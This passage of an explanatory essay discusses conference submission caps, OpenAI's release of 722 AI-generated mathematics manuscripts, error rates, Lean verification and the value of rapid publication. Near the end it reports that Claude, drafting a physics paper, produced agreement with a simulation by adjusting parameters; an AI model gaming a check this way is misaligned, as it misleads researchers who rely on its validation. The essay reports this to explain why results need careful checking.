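Conferences have an additional problem because their reviewers must compare papers by a deadline. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. It expects 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. If each paper needs three reviews, each of the 99 committee members would have to write or arrange about 48 reviews for 1,600 papers, up from 24 for 800. Submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR have grown even faster, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

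In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organizers set out four changes:

- Each author may submit at most five papers, so that the committee has time to discuss them properly.
- Reviewers will know the authors' names, because authors should stand behind their work.
- The organizers will post every submission publicly, which should discourage unfinished drafts. It also lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality.
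- Authors must provide a video, because the organizers want people to present results that they understand.

STOC's organizers worry that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding the field or why the problems matter. Such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk, which would make the conference less useful as a meeting place. They are also less likely to know how high STOC's standards are. The video addresses this concern more directly than the cap does, though an author can clearly explain a proof that contains a mistake. The organizers describe the rules as experiments and plan to adjust them.

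The computer vision conference CVPR has a much looser cap. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* allow each author up to 25 submissions, as in 2026, and the organizers will reject any beyond that without review. Under a new rule, each author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, someone must have published at one of the listed venues. The rule ties most submissions to someone who could help with the reviewing, but it is harder on newcomers. Although an established researcher can still submit 25 poor papers, a newcomer with two sound papers and no experienced co-author can submit only one of them.

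Journals outside computer science have also begun to limit submissions. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) links its cap to AI's effect on tasks such as assembling a literature review and cleaning online data.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A company can avoid these limits by publishing on a site of its choice. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with results on 372 mathematical problems. They came from an internal model unavailable to the public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

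Reading the manuscripts takes far longer. If an expert needed twenty hours for each one, all 722 would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. One wrong result can therefore invalidate others that depend on it. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but a count made after one day can't include errors that take weeks to find.

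A proof checker such as Lean is well suited to catching errors like a wrong sign, because it would reject a complete formal version of a proof if the error broke the argument. OpenAI included Lean versions of many of the proofs in its release and promised to add more, so the work was partly verified from the start.

The dispute over OpenAI's mathematics began in the summer, when the company published solutions to ten problems. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), OpenAI told its critics that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. One critic, Fournier-Facio, argued that a company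 doing high-level research must follow the same academic standards as everyone else.

OpenAI changed some of its practices before the October release. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, says that the new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and that its pace had surprised the company's mathematicians. OpenAI consulted an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to share such results. In October it published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, along with statistics on the problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly 9% of them.

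The number of attempts matters because each failed attempt can produce a convincing but false proof. If about 3,600 attempts failed and a checker wrongly accepted 1% of them, it would let through about 36 false results. With 100 failed attempts, the same checker would let through about one. A Lean proof avoids this problem because it remains valid however many attempts came before it.

Mathematicians still have to understand a result after it has been formally proved. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's advisers as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the most important results.

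### When rapid release is worth it

AI can suggest hypotheses faster than a laboratory can test them, so the backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even if research hasn't slowed. Suppose researchers think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, so the backlog grows by two a month. If AI helps them think of twenty and test twelve, the backlog grows by eight a month, even though they test 50% more. But the extra ideas help only if the researchers can tell which ones are worth testing.

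Quick publication lets other researchers use a result sooner, avoid repeating the work and look for errors that its authors missed. Schwartz's paper on the C-parameter appeared on January 5, 2026, days after he finished the project. By March, physicists were using it and working on a comparison with experimental data. But those benefits depended on the week he had spent correcting the paper, because the central formula in the earlier draft was wrong.

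Whether an unchecked result helps its readers depends on how often such results are wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a correct result saves a reader 10 hours and a wrong one wastes 100. The table applies these figures to the earlier example.

| Results released | Share that are wrong | Average effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, unchecked | 20% | 12 hours lost |
| The 901 that pass a check blind to bad assumptions | 11% | about 2 hours lost |
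| The 802 that pass a check for every kind of error | 0.25% | nearly 10 hours saved |

With these figures, releasing the results does more good than harm if fewer than about 9% of them are wrong. The threshold is higher where mistakes do less damage. A wrong guess about a knot may waste a mathematician's afternoon, while a wrong claim about a drug can waste months of a laboratory's time, so it makes sense to check drug claims more thoroughly before publishing them.

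### Which results a reader can check again

A check that a reader can rerun saves work for everyone who reviews the result later. The published results discussed so far differ greatly in how much of their checking a reader can rerun.

| Result | What a reader can rerun | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| BootLoops calculations | The public programs, including comparisons at new points | The data, the assumptions and the choice of question |
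| Nine-loop amplitude | Tests on the public files | What physicists can learn from billions of terms |
| OpenAI's August results | The Lean proofs | Whether the papers meet academic standards |
| OpenAI's October results | The Lean proofs, for many of the results | Every step of the proofs without a Lean version |
| Schwartz's C-parameter paper | The simulation that Claude compared with the theory | The derivation of the central formula |

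The C-parameter paper is the hardest of these to check, although Schwartz supervised it most closely. Agreement with the simulation is useful evidence, but Claude had produced such agreement in an early draft by adjusting parameters, so a physicist who wants to be sure of the result has to follow the derivation, as Schwartz did.

Readers can check a Lean proof of an OpenAI result without access to the model that wrote it, but they cannot check the success rate this way, because nobody outside the company can repeat the 4,000 attempts while the model stays closed. TechSpot reports that researchers objected to the model being closed.
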